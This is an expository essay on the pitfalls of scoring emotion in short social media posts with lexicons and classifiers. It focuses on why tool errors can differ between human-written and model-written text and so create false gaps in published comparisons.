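The best-known use of word counts on short posts is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, a 2014 paper by Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. Some saw fewer posts containing a positive word, others saw fewer containing a negative word, and control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The study used LIWC both to classify posts as positive or negative and to measure the outcome, which was the share of positive and negative words in the users' own posts that week.

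Users who saw fewer positive posts used a share of positive words that was 0.1 percentage points lower, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock concluded that people can catch emotions from one another online without being aware of it.

The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. A randomly chosen user from the control group would have a higher share of positive words than a randomly chosen user from the other group about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even tiny effects matter on a network as large as Facebook.

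Most of the public criticism was about consent, since users didn't know they were in an experiment. Others criticized the measure. The psychologist John Grohol objected that LIWC's makers had designed it for longer texts than status updates, and that it finds a positive word in "I am not happy". Kramer replied in a Facebook post, where he put the effect at about one fewer emotional word per thousand over the following week. This answers the worry that the experiment harmed people, but not Grohol's objection. The paper justified using LIWC by citing earlier work in which LIWC counts correlated with self-reported well-being, but the later studies of posts described above give that justification much less support.

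Grohol's objection probably does little to weaken the comparison between the groups. Facebook assigned users to groups at random, so LIWC should have misread negated phrases about equally often in each, and equal errors cancel. The conclusion that the feeds changed users' emotions is harder to defend. People may repeat words they have just read, so a feed with fewer positive words could lead to posts with fewer positive words without changing anyone's mood. Panger also asked participants how they felt while browsing and found little sign of contagion. The emotions overrepresented in posts were generally not the ones people felt while reading them.

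The comparison of the 15,000 posts can't rely on random assignment, because nobody can randomly assign a post to be human- or machine-written. People and models choose their words differently, so there is no reason to expect a tool's errors to be equal for all three sources.

### What averaging repairs and what it leaves

Researchers often defend weak scores by pointing out that they average a great many of them. The defence works for random error but not for bias, the systematic error that more data can't reduce. For any group of posts:

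average score = real average + bias for that group + remaining random error

Suppose that a researcher has many groups, such as counties or language models, and correlates their average scores with their real averages. If the bias is unrelated to the real averages, the expected correlation is:

correlation = R ÷ √(R² + B² + E² ÷ n)

Here R is the standard deviation of the real averages across groups, B is the standard deviation of the bias across groups, E is the standard deviation of the random variation between single posts, and n is the number of posts per group. The table uses R = 0.1 and E = 0.5.

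| Posts per group | Same bias in every group (B = 0) | Bias that varies as much as the real averages (B = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The two tools look equally poor with one post per group, so testing them on single posts would not tell them apart. When researchers average many posts per group, one tool becomes an almost perfect measure, but the other stays near 0.7 no matter how many posts they add.

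Studies of emotion over time come closest to the conditions in which scores can be trusted, because much the same people are writing in the morning and in the evening. Mayor and Bietti (2021), in *Twitter, time and emotions*, collected millions of tweets over four weeks and scored them with LIWC, VADER and Hu and Liu's list of positive and negative words. The daily and weekly patterns often had a similar shape whichever tool they used, but patterns based on emoji sometimes differed from those based on words. The similarity between tools is reasonable evidence that the rises and falls don't depend on one word list. It is weaker evidence that they follow people's moods, partly because Hutto and Gilbert started from LIWC's words when they built VADER.

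A tool that makes the same kinds of error on every group can still distort the size of a difference between groups. In Gandy and colleagues' data, VADER labelled 76% of the negative comments and 35% of the positive ones as negative. These figures appear to count scores near 0 as negative. If the same rates applied to two sources, one with 88% negative posts and the other with 50%, VADER would label 71% and 55% of their posts negative, so a real gap of 38 percentage points would shrink to 16. Scoring more posts would make the estimate of 16 more precise, but would not bring it closer to 38.

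Bias that differs between groups can reverse the result. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a national well-being survey. Both were averaged for each of 1,208 US counties, so random error was very small. People in counties with more of LIWC's positive words reported lower satisfaction with life, with a correlation of −0.21. LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that people have rated for happiness, did worse, at −0.27. Adjusting both samples to match the age, gender, income and education of each county's population made little difference.

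Much of the error came from very few words. *Lol*, *love* and *good* made up about a quarter of all matches with LIWC's positive list, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. Some negative words, such as *frustrating*, *embarrassing* and *critical*, were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more. Removing the three positive words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, which is still weak. Jaidka and colleagues picked those words after seeing which ones caused errors, so the improvement might be smaller on new data.

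Models trained on labelled sentences or on people's own survey answers did better. Their scores correlated with life satisfaction and happiness in the expected direction in all the main comparisons. The best method reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, but it had an advantage because Jaidka and colleagues had trained it on county-level tweets and survey answers.

Kross and colleagues found the same problem for individuals when they simulated larger samples. With enough observations, emotion words and reported feelings became significantly related, but in three of their six models the relationship ran in the wrong direction. In those models, the larger samples made an otherwise unnoticeable bias statistically significant.

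The tweets in Jaidka and colleagues' study all came from the United States, yet differences in how people there use *love* and *lol* were enough to make the happier counties look less happy. Human and model writing may well differ more than writing from two American counties does, and a sample of 5,000 posts per source would not correct the resulting error.

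## Why errors differ between human posts and model-written posts

How much a tool's errors differ between human posts and model-written posts depends on which features cause errors and how often each source uses them. Most of these features matter more in short posts, where one word on the tool's list can decide the whole score.

### What goes wrong on short posts

The table uses invented posts to show eight problems. The compound scores follow the rules in NLTK's copy of VADER, and the last column is a guess at what most readers would find.

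| Problem | Post | Compound score | Likely human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed words | Two years today. I still set a place for her | 0 | very negative |
| Sarcasm | Great, another meeting that could have been an email | 0.62 | negative |
| Slang | This soup is bussin | 0 | very positive |
| Word in another sense | Looks like rain again | 0.36 | neutral or slightly negative |
| Hashtag | Monday again #horrible | 0 | negative |
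| Emoji | "Home at last", then a red heart | 0 | positive |
| Quoted words | My landlord called the mould "a great feature" | 0.62 | negative |
| Topic word | The cancer is gone | −0.66 | very positive |

When VADER misses a word, the score moves towards 0, so a source with many missed words looks less emotional than it is. Scoring a word in the wrong sense can instead make the text look more positive or more negative. For example, *like* always adds 1.5, even when the writer is only making a comparison, so a source that uses *like* as a filler word scores slightly more positive each time.

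Topic words can shift the scores of a whole collection of posts. "Reading about the war for history class" scores −0.60 because of the word *war* alone, so prompting model A with news topics would make its posts look more negative.

In a code comment, Hutto and colleagues recommend deleting the # sign from hashtags before scoring. This lets VADER find *horrible* in the fifth example, but it doesn't help with a tag like #staystrong, which runs two words together.

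Studies have rarely counted how often each problem occurs, but some have found the combined effect to be large. *Emoji-Emotion Ranking System Using Twitter Data* (Khlebokazov, Tashimov and Shamoi, 2026) scored 100,000 English replies containing emoji, averaging 12 tokens each, with text2emotion, a lexicon tool that divides each text's emotion among five categories. Replies with a common laughing emoji averaged 0.30 for fear and 0.20 for happiness. Khlebokazov and colleagues suggest that people use the emoji in anxious or ironic conversations. It seems at least as likely that the tool misread the short replies, but the study had no human labels that could settle the question.

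Classifiers and language models avoid some of these errors, but ChatGPT still tended to mistake sarcasm for praise in the YouTube comments about opioids.

### How model-written posts differ

These errors affect human and model-written posts differently because people and models write differently. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six language models write 60,000 tweets and trained a classifier to tell them from human posts. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.97, and 0.92 with all punctuation removed, so most of the difference lies in the words.

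**Explicit emotion and upbeat endings.** *How Good Is GPT's "Emojinal Intelligence"?* (Dunn and Hopkinson, 2024) had GPT-3.5 summarise the topic of each of 2,735 human tweets and then write a new tweet on that topic. One person had written "I hate my life right now" and *smh* ("shaking my head"). GPT-3.5's version began "Feeling super overwhelmed and discouraged by my current life circumstances", then talked about staying positive and added the hashtag #staystrong.

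A lexicon has more words to match in the second tweet, including *positive*, which raises its score. The method explains part of this, because GPT-3.5 worked from a summary that already mentioned negative feelings. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. But Dunn and Hopkinson found that when the topic was negative, it often added an optimistic outlook nobody had asked for.

Polite stock phrases that contain approving words can raise the score of a neutral post. "The new library is on Mill Street" has a compound score of 0. If a model adds "I'd love to hear your thoughts", the score rises to 0.64, slightly higher than the score for "The food here is great".

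Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, applied a classifier with 28 emotion labels to academic texts and to continuations that models wrote from the same openings. The classifier labelled 8.3% of the human writing as approval, compared with 31.7% of GPT-4o's and 16.3% of GPT-5 Mini's. It scored a GPT-4o sentence about "a necessary shift that can significantly strengthen our collective resolve" at 99% for approval. Readers would probably agree that GPT-4o's prose is more approving, so some of the gap is real. But the classifier also gave the approval label to a cautious human sentence about something that "may" have a positive impact, so a tally of labels counts cautious and emphatic claims equally.

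The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Mini also means researchers can't measure the effect of stock phrases once and apply the result to later models.

Models probably write less sarcasm than people unless a prompt asks for it. When Alsadhan asked for it, the results were especially hard to score with a word list. LIWC's summary score, Tone, runs from about 1 for very negative wording to 99 for very positive. The human sarcastic posts scored 66, while DeepSeek's scored 99 and Gemini's 98. The models seem to build sarcasm out of exaggerated praise, which a word count scores as positive.

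**Plainer vocabulary.** Alsadhan also applied the Dale–Chall formula, which gives higher scores to texts with more words outside a list of familiar ones. The human texts scored 8.5 and GPT-4o's scored 1.0. Alsadhan concludes that people write more complex text, but for tweets the gap could also arise because the formula counts misspellings and slang as unfamiliar words. Either way, a lexicon made mostly of common dictionary words will probably cover more of a model's post than a person's, so fewer of the model's posts will go unscored.

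Faces made up 11 of the 20 most common emoji in Dunn and Hopkinson's human tweets but only 4 of the 20 most common in the GPT-3.5 tweets, which more often used pictures of the subject, such as a football. A tool that ignores emoji, such as NLTK's VADER, therefore misses more emotion in the human tweets.

Model-written text can be more even in style than human writing. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue published short stories. The fully trained version's style varied from story to story 0.29 times as much as that of the human originals, measured with a neural network that represents style. On simple features such as the rate of commas, it varied 0.73 times as much.

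Posts may differ from stories, but uniform text turns scoring errors that would have been random into bias. If 5,000 people write 5,000 posts, a tool will misread them in many different ways, and some of the mistakes will cancel. If a model uses the same closing phrase in a thousand posts and the tool misreads that phrase, it repeats the same mistake a thousand times, and the mistakes don't cancel.

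*DSIPA* (2026) reports that when a language model rewrites text in a neutral tone, the sentiment of human text changes more than that of model text, and it uses this difference to detect machine-written text. The difference may arise because people express emotion through informal wording that the rewrite removes, or because language models make fewer changes to text that already resembles their own.

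Length also contributes to the difference in errors. Most of the GPT-3.5 tweets that Dunn and Hopkinson print are longer than the human originals, and VADER's compound score grows with the number of emotion words. Researchers can control length in the prompt, as Alsadhan did by asking for the median length of the human posts.

### Apostrophes, asterisks and long dashes

Some errors depend only on which characters a writer uses. NLTK's VADER scores "I don't love this" at −0.52 with a straight apostrophe and +0.64 with a curly one, though a reader would hardly notice the change in apostrophe.

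VADER detects negation by checking whether a word is on a fixed list or contains *n't* with a straight apostrophe. A word with a curly apostrophe fails both tests, so VADER scores *love* in *don’t love* as if it were not negated. The list does include *dont*, so leaving out the apostrophe is safer than using a curly one.

Word matching has similar gaps. VADER splits a post at spaces, then removes punctuation from the edge of a word only if it is one of 17 marks or combinations on another list. That list has no asterisk, bracket, ellipsis, curly quotation mark or long dash, so VADER misses words attached to these characters. It also misses a single word inside straight quotation marks, because the list covers punctuation on only one side of a word. The table compares posts containing these characters with plainer versions.

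| Post | Score | Plainer version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don’t love this (curly apostrophe) | 0.64 | I don't love this (straight apostrophe) | −0.52 |
| The food here is `**great**` | 0 | The food here is great | 0.62 |
| The food was great—we stayed for hours | 0 | The food was great, we stayed for hours | 0.62 |
| The food—not great | 0.62 | The food, not great | −0.51 |
| The food here is great... | 0 | The food here is great. | 0.62 |

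The asterisks in the second row are markdown, a plain-text formatting code in which double asterisks mean bold. In the third and fourth rows, the dash joins two words into one item that isn't in the lexicon. In the fourth, the lost word is *not*, so the sign of the score flips. Typography can cause errors in scores for human posts too. People use the pattern in the last row at least as much as models do, and the same is true of the run of four exclamation marks that NLTK's VADER also fails to handle.

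The original VADER package handles some of these cases better. VaderSentimentRuby's *Module* describes a Ruby translation that, like the original, strips punctuation the way Python's function does. It removes every ASCII punctuation mark (the basic set found on a keyboard) from both ends of a word, so the word "great" is still recognized in `**great**`, "great..." and #great.

Curly quotation marks and long dashes are not ASCII characters, so they still cause trouble. vaderSentiment's *Features and Updates* lists contractions such as "wasn't very good" among the negations the original handles. But the original's check also looks for a straight apostrophe, so "I don’t love this" comes out positive there too. The R package vader strips any character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore from the ends of a word, so it should find a word inside curly quotation marks but not one joined to another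 by a dash. The quickest check is to run the pairs in the table through whichever version is installed.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics and counted the long dashes per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 used 10.6, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Telling the models to avoid markdown removed nearly all of the markdown, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words.

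At these dash rates, VADER would miss about 2% of GPT-4.1's words and about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's if every dash joined two words. These losses are small, though the rates for posts may be different. Not every dash joins words, and VADER harmlessly drops a dash with a space on each side. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) found that 67% of long dashes in US congressional press releases had no spaces around them.

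Apostrophes could matter more, because a missed negation changes the sign of a score. Suppose that 3% of one source's posts contain a phrase like "don't love", and the negation is missed because the apostrophe is curly. Each of those posts would score about 1.16 too high, raising the source's average by 0.035, about five times the random error in an average of 5,000 posts. The average would instead be too low if the posts mostly negated unfavourable words, as in "isn't horrible".

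Curly apostrophes are not a sign of machine writing, because phones produce them too. By default, the iPhone keyboard turns straight quotation marks into curly ones and two hyphens into a long dash. Posts typed on phones may therefore contain more curly apostrophes than the output of a model that uses straight ones. Software that collects or stores the posts can also change the characters, and Czuma notes that many databases of publications standardise punctuation.

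Human writing habits may also be changing. In the 146,239 press releases Czuma studied, the rate of long dashes without spaces around them was stable from 2021 to 2024 and roughly doubled in 2025. Czuma considers this consistent with staff using language models, though new staff after the 2024 election could partly explain it. A "human" sample collected in 2026 may therefore contain text that models helped to write.

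Researchers can easily prevent most typographic errors by replacing curly marks with straight ones, putting spaces around long dashes and deleting markdown asterisks in posts from all sources before scoring. Even after this cleaning, VADER gives extra weight to words in capitals but not to words in bold, so "GREAT" in a human post scores higher than a bolded "great" in a model-written one.

### A classifier that works on only one source

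Trained classifiers learn from particular writers' text instead of depending on a fixed list of punctuation. To measure how the choice of writers affects a classifier, Alsadhan trained three versions of BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, to recognise ten emotions. One learned from human posts, another from the tweets by the six models, and the third from both.

| Trained on | F1 on human posts | F1 on model-written tweets |
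|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Model-written tweets | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With ten equally common labels, random guessing would give an F1 of about 0.10. A classifier that did well on human posts was therefore only slightly better than guessing on the models' tweets, and the reverse was also true. Training on both sources recovered most of the accuracy on each, which suggests that the classifiers failed because they hadn't seen the kind of writing they were tested on.

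The drop probably overstates the problem for most researchers. The "correct" label for a model's tweet was the emotion named in the prompt, and no reader confirmed that the tweet expressed it. The prompt also told the models not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Human posts had no such rule, so the classifier may have learned to rely on the words that the models had to avoid. The human datasets that Alsadhan lists have no labels for disgust, trust or anticipation, so it isn't clear what the classifier learned for those three.

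The LIWC results raise the same question. Tweets that GPT-4o wrote to convey anger had a Tone score of 93, compared with 1 for angry human posts. Alsadhan concludes that the models failed to express anger realistically. But a model that has to convey anger without naming it might well write something like "Oh wonderful, the train is late again", which readers would find angry and LIWC would count as cheerful. The score alone is not enough to tell whether the model failed to convey anger or LIWC failed to detect it.

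Comparisons between two models have the same weakness. The classifier trained on model-written tweets reached an F1 of 0.95 on GPT-4o's tweets and 0.72 on LLaMA's. LLaMA's tweets may have expressed the requested emotions less clearly, or the classifier may have been worse at classifying them.

Errors can differ between groups of people too. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested 414 combinations of model and emotion, including language models, on more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Error rates were consistently higher for posts by men than for posts by women. Because the labels came from the writers, some of the difference may come from emotions that men felt but didn't put into words. Either way, the error rate for human posts depends on who wrote them. A sample with 80% men could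 give a different gap between people and model A than a sample with 50%, even if model A's posts stayed the same.

### How a difference in error creates a false gap

For any score, the difference between two sources has two parts:

observed gap = true gap + (error for model A − error for people)

The error for each source is the average amount by which the tool's score exceeds the true value. When human posts are compared with model-written posts, equal errors cancel, but any difference between the errors, called source-dependent error, becomes part of the measured gap in scores.

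For the share of negative posts, the error depends on two rates. A tool finds some fraction of the posts that are really negative and wrongly flags some fraction of the rest:

reported share = true share × share found + (1 − true share) × share wrongly flagged

Suppose 30% of human posts and 30% of Model A's posts are negative. The tool finds only 60% of the negative human posts, because many contain slang, sarcasm or none of the words on the tool's list, and it wrongly flags 10% of the other human posts as negative. Model A's posts express emotion more plainly, so the tool finds 85% of the negative ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

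| | People | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 30% | 30% |
| Negative posts found | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% | 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 0.70 × 0.10 = 7% | 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% |
| Reported as negative | 25% | 29% |

The tool measures model A as 4 percentage points more negative than people, though the two don't differ. It underestimates negativity by 5 points for people and by only 1 point for model A, which creates the gap.

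The tool is also more accurate on model A's posts, labeling 92% of them correctly compared with 81% of people's posts. Higher accuracy on one source doesn't make the comparison more reliable, because the tool has to make similar errors on both. A benchmark with equal numbers of posts from each source would give an overall accuracy of 86.5%, which wouldn't show that the errors differ.

The same rates can hide a real gap. If only 25% of model A's posts were truly negative, the tool would report 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 25%. That is also the figure it reports for people, so the study would miss the 5-point gap.

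Scoring more posts only makes the false result look more certain. With the rates in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the reported gap would be roughly as follows.

| Posts per source | Reported gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 points | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| 5,000 | 4 points | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 50,000 | 4 points | 3.5 to 4.5 |

The true gap of 0 lies inside the first interval and outside the other two. A small study would be inconclusive, and a study of 5,000 posts per source would show a clearly significant difference that doesn't exist. Researchers can correct for this by having people rate a sample of posts from each source and estimating the error for each.

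Li and colleagues argue that, in their results on *New Yorker* stories, classifier error can make them underreport the difference between human and model-written text but can't create it. Their classifier put 20.0% of human sentences in a group of emotions they call conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust), compared with 7.7% of sentences from the fully trained OLMo. To test the effect of error, they ran a simulation that passed the emotion shares for both sources through the classifier's measured error rates. A gap of about 20 points in emotionally charged sentences shrank to about 10.

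The conclusion holds if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on human and model text. The simulation applies a single table of error rates, from one test set of 1,000 sentences, to both, so its error rates are equal by construction. Alsadhan's results show that the same classifier can have different error rates on the two sources.

By a rough calculation that ignores false alarms, the classifier would have to detect conflict 2.6 times as often when it appears in human sentences as when it appears in OLMo's for error alone to explain the gap in conflict. That is a big difference for a classifier that Li and colleagues had adapted to fiction, so at least part of the gap is probably real. There is much weaker support for the claim that the true gap must be larger than the measured one.

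The risk is greater in studies that apply unadapted word lists to two quite different kinds of text. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) used VADER and the NRC Emotion Lexicon to compare model-written portraits of people with disabilities with posts by Reddit users. Words for illness or pain are topic words in these texts, and polite, approving phrasing in the portraits would raise their scores. Both effects could widen or narrow the gap in scores for reasons that have little to do with how the texts come across to readers.

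Error rates also depend on how the text is generated, not just on which model generates it. Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, had Qwen3 8B write replies to posts on X, first with a prompt alone and then after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of real replies. They compared each set with the human replies on grammatical features such as the share of nouns and conjunctions, using a scale on which 1 means identical proportions. For English, the prompted replies scored 0.942 and the fine-tuned ones 0.982.

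The prompted replies also received more positive emotion labels than the human ones. About 100 minutes of training brought the same model's style much closer to people's, so a tool's errors on the model's replies before and after training could differ almost as much as its errors on two different models. A researcher who has checked a tool on one model's prompted posts would have to check it again after fine-tuning the model or changing the prompt.

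## What studies comparing human and model text have found

Most published comparisons conclude that language models write either more neutrally or more positively than people. Both can be true of the same set of posts. Suppose half the posts score +0.6 for valence and half score −0.6, and a model rewrites them so that the positive posts score +0.5 and the negative ones −0.3. The average rises from 0 to 0.1, so the text has become more positive. The average distance from neutral falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so it has also become more neutral.

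The result also depends on how many of the original posts were positive. If 80% of them had been, the same rewriting would have lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.34, and a researcher would have reported that the model made the text slightly less positive. To interpret any of these studies, a reader needs to know what the human text was like.

### Rewriting people's own text

Researchers at Warwick Business School had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and compared the VADER scores before and after. Turner reports in *How Gen AI Changes the Sentiment of what we Write* that positive and negative tweets both moved towards neutral, and the negative ones moved further. Ashkan Eshghi, one of the researchers, described the result as both a shift to neutral and an overall shift towards positivity.

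Some of the change in scores probably comes from how VADER treats style. VADER scores "The food here is GOOD!!!" at 0.67 and "The food here is good" at 0.44. Readers would find the tidier version weaker too, but VADER's bonus for several exclamation marks is larger than its makers' raters supported. Rephrasing can also push scores the other way by replacing slang that VADER doesn't know with dictionary words that it does. Having readers rate a few hundred pairs of tweets would separate these effects from a real loss of emotion.

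Random error also explains some of the movement in single tweets. Part of an extreme score often comes from a misread word. When GPT-4 changes the words, the error changes too, and the score tends to move towards the middle even if the emotion is the same. This would not change the overall spread of scores, because other tweets would pick up new errors. Eshghi reported that the spread shrank, so either GPT-4 did flatten the emotion in the tweets or its more uniform wording gave VADER less to score.

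*CLEAR* (2025) used Llama 3.1 to rewrite argumentative texts with the aim of improving them. The average polarity (another word for valence) fell from 13.2%, which is mildly positive, to 11.4%. The study describes this as a move towards a more neutral tone, though the difference is less than two percentage points. Its other figures are much larger because they express each change as a percentage of the original score, so a text that goes from 1% to 20% has shifted by 1,900%. The mean shift was +629% and the median was −15%, so a few texts that started near 0 must account for the large mean.

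*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a different result. Language models revised essays about self-driving cars, and the researchers counted words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon. The revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive language but also 24% to 38% more negative language, so they were neither more neutral nor simply more positive. The increases were larger when the models revised without feedback from a human expert. These counts don't establish that readers would find the revised essays more emotional, because the models may have replaced plain words with more formal ones that happen to be in the lexicon.

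### The same climate posts, scored with two classifiers

The best-known claim that models write with less emotional intensity comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models on Social Media*. They sampled 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change, spread evenly over the months of each collection, and gave them to Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the reply task, they gave the model only the post, as if a user had typed it into a chat. In the continuation task, they told the model to assume it was the author and expand the text.

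Xu and colleagues scored all the texts with Hartmann's seven-label classifier and treated its probabilities as intensities, although a class probability mainly reflects how clearly a text fits a category. They concluded that model text is more neutral than human text and lower in emotional intensity, especially in replies. For example, the classifier labelled over half of Gemma's replies neutral for every emotional category of Reddit comment.

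Gemma's continuations kept the original emotion more often. About 34% of angry comments led to an angry continuation, and 38% of fearful comments to a fearful one. These shares look low partly because the classifier was right on only 66% of its own test texts. If a comment and its continuation are both angry, and the classifier's errors on them are independent, it will label both as angry only 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%, of the time, so Gemma's 34% should be compared with that figure, not with 100%. Neutral comments also often led to emotional continuations, with only 40% leading to a neutral one.

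The reply task has a more basic problem because Xu and colleagues compared each model reply with the post it answered rather than with human replies. The models' replies were calmer than the posts, but human replies might have been too, because someone who answers a furious post about carbon taxes may well be calmer than the person who wrote it.

Neither task set a length, which probably made the models' text look more neutral. A chat model given a tweet and no instructions often replies with several paragraphs. A reply with one sympathetic sentence among several explanatory ones can get a neutral label, even if a reader would notice the sympathy.

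The published analysis also contains errors that make its results for single emotions hard to use. Its groups of positive and negative emotions include anticipation, love, optimism, trust and pessimism, none of which Hartmann's classifier can output. That leaves joy and surprise as the only positive emotions, and surprise can be unpleasant. One sentence even reports a consistent fall in optimism, one of the missing emotions.

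A more serious problem is that the table of differences between model and human scores gives the same seven rows of results for Reddit and Twitter, in a different order and attached to different emotions. For example, the row in which model text scores lower in all eight comparisons is labelled anger for Reddit and disgust for Twitter. Two separate collections of posts would not produce identical rows, so at least one set of labels is almost certainly wrong. This affects the main conclusion, because model text is more neutral than human text in seven of the eight comparisons by the Twitter labels, but less neutral in five of them by the Reddit labels.

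Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in an earlier preprint of the study with the same title, used the same number of posts, the same Gemma and Llama 3 models and nearly the same prompts, but a different classifier. Comparing the two versions is therefore an unplanned test of how the choice of classifier affects the results. The preprint's classifier had eleven labels, including anticipation and optimism, and no neutral label.

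| Result on Reddit | Eleven labels, no neutral (2025) | Seven labels, including neutral (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry comments that Gemma continued angrily | 62% | 34% |
| Most common outcome when Gemma replied to an angry comment | anticipation or optimism | neutral |
| Conclusion about replies | biased towards positive emotion | biased towards neutral |

The models may have generated new text for the second version, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. A calm, constructive reply about climate policy probably counts as neutral if the classifier has that label, and as anticipation or optimism if it doesn't. The published finding that models "prefer neutrality" in replies therefore depends heavily on whether the classifier has a neutral label. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found something closer to the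 preprint. VADER scored models' replies to tweets as significantly more positive than the tweets, although positive tweets still tended to receive more positive replies.

### The same models next to academic prose

Two of the models in the climate study, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3 70B, also appear in a comparison by Mansfield and colleagues, where their text looks less neutral than people's. This comparison has a stronger design than the climate study because it includes a proper human baseline. Its corpus contains 8,290 human texts in six registers (blogs, film and television scripts, speech, fiction, news and academic writing). Each model received about 500 words of a text and generated the next 500, which the researchers could compare with the human author's own continuation.

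The differences were largest in academic writing. The table gives the share of academic text with each label, according to a classifier trained on Reddit comments. The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because a sentence can have several labels.

| Source | Neutral | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
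| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% |

Gemma 2 and Llama 3 thus appear more neutral than people in one study and less neutral in the other. The studies use different classifiers, but their human texts differ even more. Climate arguments on social media are heated, while academic prose is among the least emotional kinds of writing. A model that wrote in the same mildly positive tone everywhere would look flat beside the tweets and enthusiastic beside the journal articles. A researcher who calls a model "emotionally neutral" should therefore name the kind of human text used for comparison.

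Across all six registers, a classifier trained on Reddit comments gave GPT-4o's text the approval and admiration labels about twice as often as human text. In academic writing, it gave the approval label nearly four times as often, a difference hidden by the overall average. Nobody rated the models' sentences to check the labels, and the classifier may misread the conventions of academic prose in both human and model text.

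### Differences that remain after calibration

Researchers often say that better prompting would make models sound more human. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, then comparing them with replies people had written. The human replies numbered 5,000 from X, 9,840 from a politics forum on Reddit and 1,180 from Bluesky.

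Pagan and colleagues first gave the models only a description of the user they were imitating. They then calibrated the models, adjusting the set-up to make the replies more human. They added ten of the user's own replies as examples, then relevant earlier posts, and then fine-tuned the models on real replies. Finally, they had each model write 20 candidate replies and picked the best one.

The study's main result comes from a detector, a version of BERT trained to tell human replies from model replies. It was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform before calibration and about 70% to 80% of the time afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector can use any feature of the text, including topic, spelling and length, so its accuracy is not evidence that human and model replies differ in emotion.

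The evidence about emotion comes from other tools, including a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees. It separated human from model replies using features that a person can interpret, such as word length, hashtags, VADER scores and a toxicity score from another trained classifier. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model, and after calibration it was in the top three on X and Reddit.

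Pagan and colleagues conclude that emotional language remains the clearest sign of model-written text, which goes further than these results. After calibration, the most useful feature on all three platforms was average word length. A feature's importance also depends on the other features. Once the models had learned to use hashtags and emoji as people do, those features stopped helping and toxicity moved up the ranking, which could have happened even if the gap in toxicity hadn't grown. A high rank for toxicity also doesn't show whether the models were too polite or too rude. The written results highlight toxicity but not the VADER scores, so the forest offers little support for the claim about sentiment.

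The evidence comes mainly from Empath, which counts words in 194 categories. Before calibration, many models differed from people in categories such as positive emotion, affection and optimism. After calibration, the number of categories with significant differences on X fell to 7, from between 15 and 20, and only three of the nine models still showed any. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion still differed on Reddit.

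Sample size may explain part of the ranking between platforms. Before calibration, Reddit had the largest number of significant differences and Bluesky the smallest, and Reddit also had the largest sample and Bluesky the smallest. Reddit's sample has about eight times as many replies as Bluesky's, so a test on it can detect a difference roughly a third as large. Sample size doesn't explain everything, because after calibration X had fewer significant differences than Bluesky despite its larger sample.

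Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models for the detector to identify, but they also had some of the largest numbers of Empath differences from human text. Detectability therefore can't be used to judge whether a model's emotions match people's. The study didn't include ratings from readers, so it's unknown whether the toxicity classifier and Empath work equally well on human and model replies.

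### Models asked to write angry, sad or distressed posts

A model might write calmly by default but express strong emotion on request. Alsadhan asked six models to write tweets that each conveyed a given emotion without naming it, and these tweets can be used to test that possibility. The table gives the tweets' scores on LIWC's Tone, where a low number means negative wording.

| Emotion | Human posts | Model-written tweets |
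|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1 | GPT-4o 93, DeepSeek 94 |
| Sadness | 1 | Jais 3, DeepSeek 96 |
| Fear | 1 | GPT-4o 31, Gemini 39 |
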